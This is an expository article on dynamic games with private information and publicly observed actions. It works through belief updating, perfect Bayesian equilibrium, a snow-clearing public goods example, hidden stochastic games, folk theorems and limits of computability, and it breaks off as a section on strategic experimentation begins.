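# Hidden states with public action histories: forming beliefs and finding equilibria in dynamic games

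## Players, hidden states and public records

A dynamic game is a model of several decision-makers who act over a number of periods, where what each of them gets depends on what all of them do. Game theorists call the decision-makers players and their choices actions. Players often know different things. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, give the example of advertisers who bid repeatedly for space on a website. Each advertiser privately knows what its product is worth, while everyone can see the past bids. Games that combine private circumstances with a public record of moves have their own theory, which is simpler than the theory of games in which moves are hidden as well.

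A private state, which economists usually call a type, is a fact that matters for the game and that only one player observes. It can be a lasting trait, such as a firm's cost of production, or something the player acquires during the game, such as a card in poker, and it can stay fixed or change as the game goes on. In the standard model, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi's papers of 1967 and 1968, chance, which game theorists call nature, moves first and assigns the private states with probabilities that every player knows. These probabilities are the prior. Players who share a prior can still form different beliefs, but only because they have observed different things.

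### A two-period public goods game

One small game illustrates nearly all the vocabulary. Vasal and colleagues adapted it from a textbook example by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, whose version has a continuous range of costs. Suppose two neighbours share a path that needs clearing of snow on two mornings, and one neighbour's work is enough.

In each of the two periods, both players decide simultaneously whether to contribute. If at least one contributes, both get 1. If neither does, both get 0. A contributor also incurs a cost of either 0.2 (low) or 1.2 (high). Before play starts, Nature draws each player's cost independently, with a 0.1 probability of a high cost. Each player's cost stays the same in both periods, and only that player knows it. Before the second period, both players see what both did in the first. A player's total payoff is the undiscounted sum of their payoffs from the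 two periods.

| A player's own choice in one period | Payoff if the other contributes | Payoff if the other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute, at low cost | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Contribute, at high cost | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Do not contribute | 1 | 0 |

A low-cost player would rather contribute than go without, but would prefer that the other player contribute. A high-cost player loses by contributing, at least within a single period. So each has a reason to want to know the other's cost, and the only evidence is what the other did in the first period. We can calculate what to infer from that evidence and which plans remain worth following once both players make the inference.

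### Histories, strategies and common knowledge

A player's action is 1 if they contribute and 0 if they don't. At the start of the second period, the public action history, which lists everyone's past actions, is 00, 01, 10 or 11. A player's private history is everything that player has observed, which here is the public action history and the player's own cost.

A strategy specifies an action, or probabilities over actions, for every private history the player could face, including ones the player does not expect. In *Mathematics of Games*, a German exercise sheet, Draque Penso and Maßberg (2013) write a strategy for a game of the same form as a pair of rules. The first rule gives the probability of contributing in the first period for each possible cost. The second gives the probability of contributing in the second period for each combination of cost and one of the four records. With two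 possible costs, the first rule contains two numbers and the second contains eight.

Ten numbers per player is manageable, but the count grows quickly because any of the four pairs of choices can follow any earlier record. Each extra period therefore multiplies the number of possible records by four. A third period would add 32 numbers to each player's strategy, and before period 11 there would be 4¹⁰ possible records, a little over a million. In general, with N players who each have k actions, the number of records before period t is k^(N(t−1)), which grows exponentially with t. These counts assume that costs never change. If each player's cost could switch between low and high every period, a private history would also contain the sequence of that player's own costs, and each player would have about two billion private histories to plan for in period 11. Vasal and colleagues call the general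 problem computationally intractable because of this growth.

A record is public when it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late. Suppose every student knows this, but each thinks nobody else does. If one of them then says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge. In the public goods game, the first-period choices are common knowledge, and so are the rules, the payoffs and the prior. If player 1 had seen both choices but was unsure whether player 2 had, player 1 could not predict which of player 2's second-period plans would take effect.

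### Beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

A belief is a probability distribution over the things a player cannot see, and the rule for revising it is Bayes' rule. Take each possible state, multiply its prior probability by the probability of the observed action in that state, and divide by the overall probability of the action:

P(state | action) = P(action | state) × P(state) ÷ P(action)

In *Multistage Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Battigalli (2026) works through a miniature poker game in which two players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose player 1 always bets with a king or a queen, and bluffs by betting with a jack with probability q. Player 2 holds the queen, so before seeing a bet, player 2 thinks a jack and a king are equally likely. After a bet, the probability of a jack is q/(1 + q). This is one quarter if player 1 bluffs with a third of jacks, and zero if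 player 1 never bluffs. If player 1 always bluffs, it stays at one half because the bet carries no information.

Player 2 sees the bet in all of these cases. To interpret it, player 2 also needs q, which is part of player 1's strategy.

Player 1, holding the jack and wondering whether to bluff, wants to know what player 2 will think on seeing a bet. A belief about another player's belief is called a higher-order belief, and these can be nested. In Thomas Schelling's well-known example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a couple lose each other in a department store. The husband should look on the second floor only if he expects his wife to look there. She will look there only if she expects him to, so he must also consider her expectations about his expectations, and this chain of reasoning has no obvious end.

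The regress into higher-order beliefs is a practical worry in dynamic games. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026), which revisits the problem, recounts that early work on continuous-time games already recognised that the regress could force players to base their strategies on the entire history of their information. This is not always necessary. In *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types*, Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2020) studied players who each get a private, noisy observation of the same hidden fact, which seems to require an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. They showed that each player's own belief, together with a suitably defined public belief, can replace the whole hierarchy.

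### Strategies from beliefs, beliefs from strategies

If nothing is hidden, an analyst can solve the last period of a game as a separate game and work back. Private states prevent this. Manea (2010) points out in *14.126 Game Theory* that no part of such a game smaller than the whole can be treated as a separate game, even when the players see each other's actions. How two neighbours should behave on the second morning depends on what each believes about the other's cost, so the second-morning problem is not well defined until someone specifies those beliefs. A solution therefore has to include both strategies and beliefs.

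The usual solution is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which each player's plan is optimal at every point given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The rule does not apply after an action to which the strategies give probability zero, because the formula would then divide by zero. Manea warns that the literature has no agreed definition beyond this core, and that different authors add different conditions.

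The two halves of the definition depend on each other, because players choose strategies based on their beliefs and form those beliefs by assuming that the others are following their equilibrium strategies. *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) illustrates this circularity with a firm that dominates a market and faces a possible entrant. The entrant is weak or strong with equal probability and knows which it is. If it enters, the incumbent can collude and earn 50, or fight and earn 60 against a weak entrant but nothing against a strong one.

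A plan in which only strong entrants enter is not an equilibrium. The incumbent would conclude from entry that the entrant is strong and would collude, so a weak entrant would enter too. If both kinds enter, the incumbent learns nothing from entry, and the probability of a weak entrant stays at one half. Fighting then yields an average payoff of 30, so the incumbent colludes, and both kinds are willing to enter. The incumbent's belief is consistent with these strategies, and the strategies are optimal given that belief, so together they form an equilibrium, though not the only one in this game.

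Mathematicians call a pair that reproduces itself in this way a fixed point. To find one, Rasmusen advises thinking about the game, guessing a plausible set of strategies and testing it. He says algorithms "are not useful". His advice works well enough for a game with one entrant and one decision about that entrant. Over many periods, the guess has to cover every history at once, because changing a late strategy alters the value of earlier actions, and changing an early strategy alters what everyone believes later. Ten years after Rasmusen, Vasal and colleagues wrote that there was still no universal method for breaking the problem into smaller pieces, although they had one for a particular kind of equilibrium.

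Beliefs and strategies depend on each other only where there is signalling, which occurs when an action that depends on a private state changes what others believe about that state. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015) make the same qualification in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*. Vasal and colleagues mention models of industry in which firms draw new, independent set-up costs every period. A firm's decision to enter may well reveal its current cost, but that cost doesn't help predict the next one, so other firms have no use for the information. In the public goods game, a player's cost is the same in both periods, so a first-period choice can reveal information that is useful to the other player in the second.

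### Two things a player may not know

A player in a dynamic game can be unsure about the other players' private states and about their past actions. In the public goods game, players are unsure only about states. When the second period starts, player 1 knows what happened in the first, and player 1's belief is a single number, the probability that player 2's cost is high.

Suppose instead that the first-period choices were hidden. Player 2 has two possible costs and two possible choices, so player 1 would need a probability for each of the four combinations. If each player also receives a private, unreliable hint about what the other did, player 2's next move may depend on that hint, so player 1 has to guess at the hint too. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) deals with such games, in which every player needs a belief about the others' past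 actions and private observations. In *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (2023), too, each player's actions are part of that player's private information.

Fudenberg and Tirole introduced their version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium for the simpler case of multi-period games with observed actions, according to *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026). Ohio State University's lecture slides *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* restrict the concept to such games, on the ground that its beliefs are about nature's choice of private states and not about which moves have taken place. Other authors use the name more broadly. The core definition above also makes sense with hidden actions, but beliefs must then cover past moves as well as private states.

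When players can see all past actions, player 1 no longer has to reconstruct the past or wonder what player 2 thinks it was. Some difficulties remain. Player 1 still needs to know player 2's strategy to interpret player 2's actions, the number of possible records still multiplies by four every period, and player 2's future actions are as uncertain as before. It is still an open question how much of the difficulty of dynamic games comes from uncertainty about past actions.

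## Checking what each player can see

A short description of a game often leaves open whether past actions are public. Players may see what a neighbour did but not someone further away, or they may find out a week late. An analyst can settle this by listing, for each player and each period, everything that player has observed by the time they must choose.

In the public goods game, player 1's list before the first morning contains only player 1's own cost. Before the second morning, it also contains both first-period choices and the payoff player 1 got. Player 2's list has the same form. The analyst then sorts the items into common information, which is on every player's list, and private information, which is everything else. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012) point out in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* that this sorting is always possible, although one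 part may be empty. The private part is empty if both players see all observations and actions, and the common part is empty if each sees only their own observations.

Each neighbour's cost is private, and both neighbours see the first-period choices. Each payoff appears on only one neighbour's list, but seeing it adds no private information. Player 1, for example, can work out their own payoff from their own cost and the two choices.

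Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018) formalize the test in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II*. Aₜ₋₁ is the set of all players' actions in period t−1, and Zₜ is everything the players all observe together at the start of period t. Past actions are public if Aₜ₋₁ ⊆ Zₜ in every period. This means everyone always sees all of last period's actions, so a game fails the test if any player misses another player's action even once.

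The remaining step is to compare each player's list with everything that could affect the rest of the game. The player must guess anything missing from the list. On the second morning, the only fact about the past missing from player 1's list is player 2's cost.

### Three layouts

Who sees the state and who sees the actions together determine what players have to guess. Three combinations come up again and again.

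| Layout | Common information | Private information | What a player must guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hidden from everyone, public actions | Past actions and public signals | None | The state |
| Private states, public actions | Past actions and any public signals | Own state | The others' states |
| Private states, hidden actions | At most some public signals | Own state, own past actions, any private signals | The others' states, past actions and private signals |

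*Stochastic games with hidden states* (Yamamoto, 2019) studies a model in which no player sees the state, but all players see every action and the same noisy public signal. In one example, the state is the number of fish in a gulf. The fishermen start from the same prior and see the same evidence, so they hold the same belief about the stock after every history. Although they are uncertain about the stock, each knows exactly what the others believe, so there is no need to track their beliefs about one another's beliefs.

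The public goods game has private states and public actions. Battigalli (2023), in *Multistage Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, writes a strategy for such a game as βᵢ(aᵢ | θᵢ, h), the probability that player i takes action aᵢ given i's private state θᵢ and the record h. The record has no subscript because it is the same for everybody. Some players may have no private state, as in a game between one informed and one uninformed player who see each other's moves. There can also be public evidence besides the actions. In the model of Ouyang and colleagues, everyone sees all the actions and a noisy observation of each player's private state.

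If actions are hidden, each player's own past actions also belong on the private list. *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* includes a small example with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees a number that is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and she either keeps it or flips its sign. Bob gets a reading of the original number, which is right 80% of the time, and must respond to the new number without seeing whether Alice flipped it. How he should interpret the reading depends on Alice's strategy. If the reading is 1, the new number is 1 with probability 0.8 if she always keeps the number, and 0.2 if she always flips it.

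### What common knowledge adds

Two players can have the same item on their lists without either knowing that the other has it. The sorting procedure works only because Nayyar and colleagues, like most authors in this field, assume that the information structure is common knowledge. Under that assumption, an item on every list is public.

Suppose instead that each neighbour secretly watches the path from behind a curtain, and neither knows whether the other is watching. Even if both see exactly who clears the snow, player 1 has to guess whether player 2 was watching. That fact matters for the game and only player 2 observes it, so it is a private state in its own right. Leaving it out of the analysis makes the game look simpler than it is.

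The difference is clearest when a player deviates from the expected plan. Tavafoghi and colleagues say their results depend on one broad condition: if any player can detect a deviation, all players must be able to detect it at the same time from common information alone. Public actions ensure this. Without this condition, a player who alone notices a deviation will revise their beliefs, while the others will keep their old beliefs and misjudge what that player will do next.

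### Games that nearly pass the test

**Actions seen late.** Suppose the neighbours learn about each other's choices two mornings later than usual. Each neighbour's latest two choices are then hidden from the others, and all older choices are public. With two actions and a fixed extra delay of d periods, a player has to consider at most 2ᵈ sequences of hidden choices for each opponent, however long the game lasts.

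*Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) covers delays of this kind, which are fixed and finite but differ between pairs of players. In a repeated game, the players face the same one-period game again and again. Under the folk theorem, a central result about such games, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. The theorem still holds with these delays, so patient players need not lose anything, even though they have to guess the most recent moves and one player may already know of a move that another has yet to see.

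Random delays are harder to handle. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) studies games in which each player's delay is random, up to a fixed bound, and relates them to a version in which all signals arrive instantly. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2013) also allow some signals never to arrive. They still obtain a folk theorem, but a player who has received news of an action cannot be sure that anyone else has.

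A game passes the test if players see each other's actions immediately but share their private observations after a delay, though the delay can affect how they form beliefs. Nayyar and colleagues show that if everyone shares all observations and actions after one period, the belief based on common information is strategy-independent, meaning that anyone can compute it from what they have observed without knowing the players' strategies. With longer delays, this is no longer true in general.

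**Actions seen by only some players.** *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players in a network who see only their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to them. When a player deviates, that player's neighbours know immediately. Everyone else depends on messages, which may be false because a player could gain by accusing an innocent neighbour.

Benso's procedure for spreading the deviator's name takes n − 3 blocks of 2n − 3 periods each, where n is the length of the longest loop in the network. For ten players in a ring, this takes 7 × 17 = 119 periods. If actions were public, everyone would know by the next period. Benso proves that the folk theorem holds, under a standard condition on payoffs, if removing any single player leaves the network connected. Otherwise the theorem can fail, because some player is the only channel between two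 parts of the network and can suppress or distort the news.

**Noisy public signals of actions.** *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) distinguishes between imperfect public monitoring, in which all players see the same unreliable signal of one another's behaviour, and imperfect private monitoring, in which each player has only their own imperfect information. Having a public signal on every player's list is not enough, because the action behind it is only on the list of the player who took it. A player who secretly deviates can also interpret the next signal better than the others can.

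In Yamamoto's fishing model, players see the actions and share one belief about the state. In his *We Can Cooperate Even When the Monitoring Structure Will Never Be Known* (2017), players can't see the actions either, only a noisy public signal. A player who has deviated may then hold a different belief about the state from everyone else, even though they all saw the same signal.

Public actions can have private outcomes. For example, two firms might post their prices openly without knowing the state of demand, and each might see only its own sales. The prices meet the requirement that actions be public, but each firm's sales give it private evidence about demand, and it may set a price partly to learn from the sales that follow. Once the firms act on that evidence, each has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs, which is the problem Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos had to deal with.

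Modellers often rule out this problem with an assumption that is easy to miss. In the general model of Vasal and colleagues, a player's payoff can depend on the other players' private states, so anyone who saw their own payoff could infer something about those states. Players therefore do not observe their payoffs until the game ends. A footnote gives the alternative of letting each player's payoff depend only on that player's own state and the public actions. The public goods game meets that condition, so its players can see their payoffs without learning anything more about the others' states. Yamamoto similarly assumes that either payoffs depend only on the actions and the public signal, or players do not see them. In the more general model in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024), players do not automatically observe their payoffs, so the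 modeller has to list a payoff explicitly among the things a player learns.

### One hidden round of the public goods game

Suppose that in the first period high-cost players never contribute and low-cost players contribute with probability 20/27, a figure taken from an equilibrium of the game with public choices. Since 90% of players have a low cost, each player contributes with probability 0.9 × 20/27 = 2/3. These strategies stay fixed here for illustration, but hiding the choices would change the players' incentives and might well change their behavior.

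When the choices are public, a contribution proves that the contributor's cost is low. Not contributing raises the probability that a player's cost is high from 0.1 to 0.1 ÷ (1/3) = 0.3. Both players can do this calculation for either player, so each knows what the other believes.

If the choices are hidden instead, the neighbours are told only whether at least one of them contributed. They can see that the path is clear, but not who cleared it. If it is still covered in snow, both know that neither contributed, and their beliefs are the same as with public choices. If it is clear, what a player learns depends on what that player did. A player who stayed indoors knows that the other cleared it, which means the other has a low cost. A player who went out learns nothing about the other, because the path would have been clear whatever the other did.

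| Who contributed in the first period | Player 1's probability that player 2 has a high cost, if choices are public | The same probability, if players learn only whether anyone contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Only player 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0 | 0.1 |

After one hidden round, player 1's own belief is still a single number, but a player 1 who contributed is uncertain what player 2 believes about player 1's cost. With probability 2/3, player 2 contributed too, learned nothing, and still thinks there is a 0.1 chance that player 1's cost is high. With probability 1/3, player 2 did not contribute, saw a clear path, and concluded that player 1's cost is certainly low, which puts the chance of a high cost at 0.

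This affects the second morning, since a player who is certain that the other has a low cost has more reason to leave the work to them. After contributing, player 1 faces three possible opponents: a low-cost player who contributed (probability 2/3), a low-cost player who did not (7/30) and a high-cost player who did not (1/10). The two low-cost opponents have the same payoffs but different beliefs, so they may act differently. If choices were public, player 1 would know which of these two was possible.

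The public belief also becomes less useful. Someone who knew the strategies and learned only that the path was clear would put the probability that player 2's cost is high at (0.1 × 2/3) ÷ (8/9) = 0.075. Player 1 never holds that belief, because the right probability for player 1 is either 0.1 or 0, depending on what player 1 did. Tavafoghi and colleagues note that in hidden-action games generally, a player's belief is private information and differs from the belief based on common information.

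The two costs are also no longer independent. If the path is clear, at least one player must have a low cost, so anyone who then learned that player 1's cost was high could conclude that player 2's was low. *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* warns that independence can disappear in this way when players do not observe actions. Public choices keep the costs independent here, because each choice is evidence only about the cost of the player who made it.

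### Counting the possible pasts

With two actions and t hidden rounds, each opponent may have played any of up to 2ᵗ sequences, and the opponent's next move may depend on which one it was. Ten hidden rounds allow 1,024 sequences, and twenty allow more than a million. If a cost has two possible values, the number of combinations doubles. With several opponents, the total is the product of the numbers for each.

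The count is an upper limit because evidence can rule out some sequences. Suppose the neighbours learn after every round whether anyone contributed. A player who contributed in k rounds is then unsure what the other player did only in those rounds, and so has at most 2ᵏ sequences to consider for the other player.

When actions are public, every player knows all past actions. Player 1 has to guess only player 2's cost, so the number of possibilities stays at two however long the game lasts. If costs changed over time, player 2 would also have a private record of old costs. But in a game like this one, old costs do not affect later payoffs, so player 1 has to guess only the current cost if player 2's strategy does not depend on the old ones.

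This is consistent with the earlier finding that the number of public records grows fourfold every period. Each record is a situation for which a player needs a plan, and the 2ᵗ sequences are the possibilities the player must weigh within one such situation when choosing after the hidden rounds are over.

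## When the state is hidden from every player

The easiest case to analyse is when the state is hidden from every player and all the evidence, including every action, is public. Renault and Ziliotto (2018), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, call this a hidden stochastic game. In a stochastic game, a changing state affects the payoffs, and the players' actions can affect how the state changes. In one of their examples, two firms extract the same exhaustible resource without knowing how much is left.

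### One belief for everyone

Let μ(ω) be the probability the players currently give to state ω. Let π(y, ω′ | ω, a) be the probability that actions a in state ω produce the signal y and lead to state ω′ in the next period. Yamamoto gives the rule for the next period's belief μ′:

μ′(ω′) = Σ_ω μ(ω) π(y, ω′ | ω, a) ÷ Σ_ω μ(ω) π(y | ω, a)

This is Bayes' rule again, except that the numerator also allows for the state to change. Everything on the right-hand side is public, so players who start from the same prior compute the same belief after every period.

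The players' strategies do not appear in the formula. If the players choose a with probability s(a | h) after the record h, that factor multiplies every term of the numerator and the denominator. It is the same in every term because nobody's choice can depend on a state that nobody sees, so it cancels. In the miniature poker game it did not cancel, because player 1 bet with different probabilities on a jack and a king. Renault and Ziliotto point out that the belief here depends on past actions and signals but not on strategies. The belief is still well defined after an action that nobody expected.

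In a hypothetical market with two firms, demand starts in a boom or a slump with equal probability, and each month it stays as it was with probability 0.9. Both firms post their prices openly, and the market price is low if either posts a low price. A trade body then publishes total sales, which are strong or weak. At the high price, sales are strong with probability 0.8 in a boom and 0.4 in a slump. At the low price, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. Profits depend only on prices and total sales, so they provide no further evidence about demand.

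Suppose both firms post the high price and sales are strong. The probability that the month was a boom is (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3. Demand may then change, so the probability of a boom next month is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.63. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Market price | Probability of strong sales | Belief in a boom next month after strong sales | The same belief after weak sales |
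|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Low | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Sales at the low price are usually strong whatever the state of demand, so the firms learn little from them. A firm that wants to learn about demand has a reason to keep its price high even when a low price would earn slightly more that month.

The table also shows how the firms' beliefs would differ if prices were secret. Suppose firm 1 cuts its price while firm 2 assumes that both prices are high. After strong sales, firm 1 puts the probability of a boom at 0.52 and firm 2 puts it at 0.63. After weak sales, firm 1 puts it at 0.37 and firm 2 at 0.30. Firm 1 can work out firm 2's belief, but firm 2 wrongly thinks that firm 1 shares it.

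### A game whose state is the belief

Since everyone knows μ, it can take the place of the hidden state. The payoff from actions a becomes the average of the payoffs in each state, weighted by μ. The belief then moves, with probabilities that depend on the actions. In the pricing game, if the belief starts at 0.5 and both firms post high prices, it moves to 0.63 with probability 0.6 and to 0.30 with probability 0.4. With μ as the state, the only thing a firm does not know when it sets its price is what price the other firm will set.

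Renault and Ziliotto note that the converted game has the same equilibrium payoffs as the original. They measure patience by the discount factor δ, a number below 1 by which players multiply a payoff for each period they wait for it. For any fixed δ, there is an equilibrium in which each player's choice depends only on the current belief. In other equilibria, players' choices can depend on more of the record. Even a signal that carries no information about the state can help players coordinate, so the conversion must keep the signals as well as the beliefs.

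With only one player, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of a decision-maker who acts without seeing the state. A large body of theory about POMDPs therefore carries over to games. Suppose a planner wants the highest possible total payoff for all the players. Write W(μ, a) for the expected total payoff this period, and f(μ) for the best long-run average, with later periods discounted. Then:

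f(μ) = max over a of [(1 − δ) W(μ, a) + δ Σ_y P(y | μ, a) f(μ′)]

Here μ′ is the belief after a and y. The planner weighs today's payoff against the value of tomorrow's belief, which depends on both how the actions affect the state and what the signal reveals. The function f is convex in μ, so better information about the starting state never makes the planner worse off on average.

Demand in the pricing game has only two states, but the belief has four possible values after one month and up to sixteen after two, and the number grows without limit as the game goes on. Theorems about stochastic games with finitely many states therefore do not apply directly to the converted game. Many of them rely on players being able to move the game from any state to any other, and Yamamoto observes that this never holds for beliefs. Players can reach only finitely many beliefs in any finite time, so almost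 all beliefs remain out of reach.

### What patient players can sustain

The folk theorem, by which patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs, also holds for these games. Yamamoto's proof needs three conditions. First, the players must all see a common random number each period. Second, the set of payoffs the theorem covers must have as many dimensions as there are players, so that the group can punish one player without punishing everyone. Third, and harder to check, the feasible payoffs and the worst payoff the others can force on a player must not depend on the prior when players are very patient. Otherwise a player could deviate today, shift everyone's belief, and permanently change which rewards and punishments are available.

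The proof has to change the usual punishment. In an ordinary repeated game, the other players hold a deviator to the lowest possible payoff for a fixed number of periods and then return to cooperation. With a hidden state, the harshest punishment is a plan for an infinite game, and beliefs may change so much that the deviator does considerably better than the minimum over any fixed number of periods. In Yamamoto's proof, the players use the common random number to decide each period whether to continue the punishment. If it continues with probability 0.99, it lasts 100 periods on average, and the payoffs during it are those of an infinite game with discount factor 0.99δ. The players can then use the harshest plan for that infinite game to hold the deviator to its minimum payoff.

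A simple test for the third condition is full support, which requires every signal and every next state to have positive probability, whatever the current state and actions. Players can then never rule out a state. The pricing game has full support. Suppose one pair of firms starts out certain of a boom and another certain of a slump. If both pairs keep prices high and see strong sales for three months, the probabilities they assign to a boom are 0.84 and 0.42. After six such months, they are 0.82 and 0.75. The initial belief matters less over time, and the early months hardly matter to a very patient player.

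Full support fails in many natural cases. In the fishing game, the stock cannot be at its maximum tomorrow if the fishermen catch a lot today. Yamamoto therefore replaces it with a weaker condition called uniform connectedness, which concerns only the set of states that players have not ruled out. There are finitely many such sets, so the idea of steering from one to another makes sense again. A game is uniformly connected if every state ω meets one of two requirements:

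- Players can become certain that the state is ω. From any prior, some sequence of actions achieves this with a probability that never falls below a fixed positive number.
- Players cannot stay certain that the state is ω. Whatever they do, the set of states they consider possible may eventually become one that they can reach from any prior.

One version of the fishing game shows how players can meet the first requirement. Suppose the gulf holds at most ten fish, the stock grows by at most one fish per period, and an empty gulf cannot recover while anyone is fishing. The two fishermen wait ten periods, which gives the stock a chance to reach ten, and then both start fishing. Whenever each catches one fish, the largest possible stock falls by at least one. After eight such periods, at most two fish are left. If each then catches one more, the fishermen know the gulf is empty. This sequence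 is unlikely, but its probability has a positive lower bound whatever the fishermen believed at the start.

A game can also fail the test. Yamamoto describes a single player whose hidden state alternates between A and B. The player earns 1 for matching the state and −1 for missing it, sees no useful signal, and does not see the payoffs until the end. A player who knows the first state earns 1 in every period. One who starts with a 50–50 belief keeps it forever and earns 0 on average, however patient the player is. A signal that is more common in A than in B would be enough to remove this gap, because the odd-numbered periods all share one state, and the player could eventually identify it from how often the signal appears in those periods.

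Uniform connectedness is enough for the feasible payoffs. The worst payoff that the others can force on a player needs a separate condition, robust connectedness, because that player will try to steer the belief elsewhere. This condition requires that, for each set of states, either the others can make it the set of possible states whatever the player does, or the player can escape from it. It must also be possible for beliefs that start from different priors to end up assigning zero probability to the same states.

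### Games with no limit as patience grows

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value is the payoff that player 1 can guarantee and player 2 can hold player 1 to. If the players observe the state and there are finitely many states and actions, the value converges as the players become more patient. Ziliotto (2016), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, showed that it need not converge when the state is hidden, even if both players see all actions, know their payoffs and hold the same belief. This refuted a general conjecture that Jean-François Mertens had made in the 1980s.

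Ziliotto's game has seven states, and play moves back and forth between two zones. Player 1 gets 1 per period in one zone and 0 in the other, and the player doing badly in the current zone decides when to leave. If the hidden state is bad when that player leaves, play enters a trap where they get the worst payoff forever. The state is certainly bad on arrival in a zone, and each period of waiting brings good or bad news with equal probability. For player 1, good news halves the probability that the state is bad, and bad news returns it to 1. Getting this probability down to 1/2ⁿ requires n pieces of good news in a row, which takes on the order of 2ⁿ periods.

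Let λ = 1 − δ, which is close to zero for a patient player. Ziliotto's formulas imply that a player who leaves at risk r loses roughly r + 2λ/r, where r is the loss from the danger of the trap and 2λ/r is the loss from waiting. The total is smallest at r = √(2λ), where it equals 2√(2λ). Player 1 can leave at a risk of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but player 2's risk falls only with every second piece of good news, so player 2 has to choose from 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on.

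If λ is 1/2¹³, the ideal risk is 1/64, which both players can choose. If λ is 1/2¹⁵, the ideal is 1/128, which only player 1 can choose. Player 2 must choose half or double the ideal, and either choice raises player 2's cost from 2√(2λ) to 2.5√(2λ). If λ is 1/2¹⁷, the ideal is 1/256, which both players can choose. For patient players, player 1's payoff is close to player 2's cost divided by the sum of both costs. This ratio approaches 1/2 along the values of λ where both players can choose the ideal, and 2.5/4.5 = 5/9 along those where only player 1 can. The value therefore keeps moving between values near 1/2 and values near 5/9, however patient the players become.

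Renault and Ziliotto extended the construction behind the swing from 1/2 to 5/9 to a game with thirteen states that is not zero-sum and treats both players alike. In every equilibrium of one version, each player gets between 0.25 and 0.35 for some discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for others, also arbitrarily close to 1. The gap remains if the payoffs change slightly or the players can communicate. No way of picking an equilibrium for each discount factor makes the payoffs converge. In stochastic games with observed states, such a choice always exists, even when the set of equilibrium payoffs does not converge. Renault and Ziliotto conclude that even an expert would struggle to say what very patient players are likely to do.

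These games do not contradict Yamamoto's theorem, because they fail its conditions. Once play enters a trap it never leaves, so what is feasible depends on where the game starts. Whether the value has a limit can also depend on the length of a period. Novikov (2024), in *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration*, gives a similar game whose value has no limit when periods have a fixed length, but has one if the periods also shrink towards zero. With finitely many observed states and actions, either both limits exist or neither does.

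### What an algorithm can compute

A related way to study long games is to look for a uniform value, a long-run average payoff that each player can guarantee, to within any small margin, in every sufficiently long game. With one player, this value always exists, even if the signals carry no information about the state. But Madani and colleagues proved in 2003 that approximating it in that case is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it correctly for every such problem.

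Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, found a class of zero-sum games where more is possible. They adapted a condition that Wolfgang Doeblin introduced for Markov chains, which are random processes without players. The condition requires that for every margin ε there be a number of periods m and a positive probability d that work for all strategies. Whatever strategies the players use, there must be some belief such that, from any starting belief, the players' belief after m periods is within ε of it with probability at least d. In effect, there is a regular chance that the starting belief stops mattering.

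Under this condition, the uniform value exists and does not depend on the prior. An algorithm can also approximate it to any accuracy if m and d are computable from ε. The method replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite grid and adds a limited memory of recent play. Existing algorithms can solve the resulting finite game, and its payoffs provably stay close to those of the original. Exact computation remains undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether the value exceeds a given number.

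One of the sufficient conditions given by Chatterjee and colleagues is Yamamoto's full support, which requires every combination of signal and next state to have positive probability from every state and under every pair of actions. A zero-sum game with the demand and sales probabilities of the pricing example would therefore have a uniform value that a computer could approximate. The condition excludes many games, including those with traps. Chatterjee and colleagues also tried a more permissive notion of forgetting, but found a game that satisfies it and has no uniform value.

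### Learning from each other's experiments

In the pricing game, information about demand is a by-product of selling. In games of strategic experimentation, learning is the main issue. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) compares two versions of such a game. Actions are public in both versions, but their results are public in only one.

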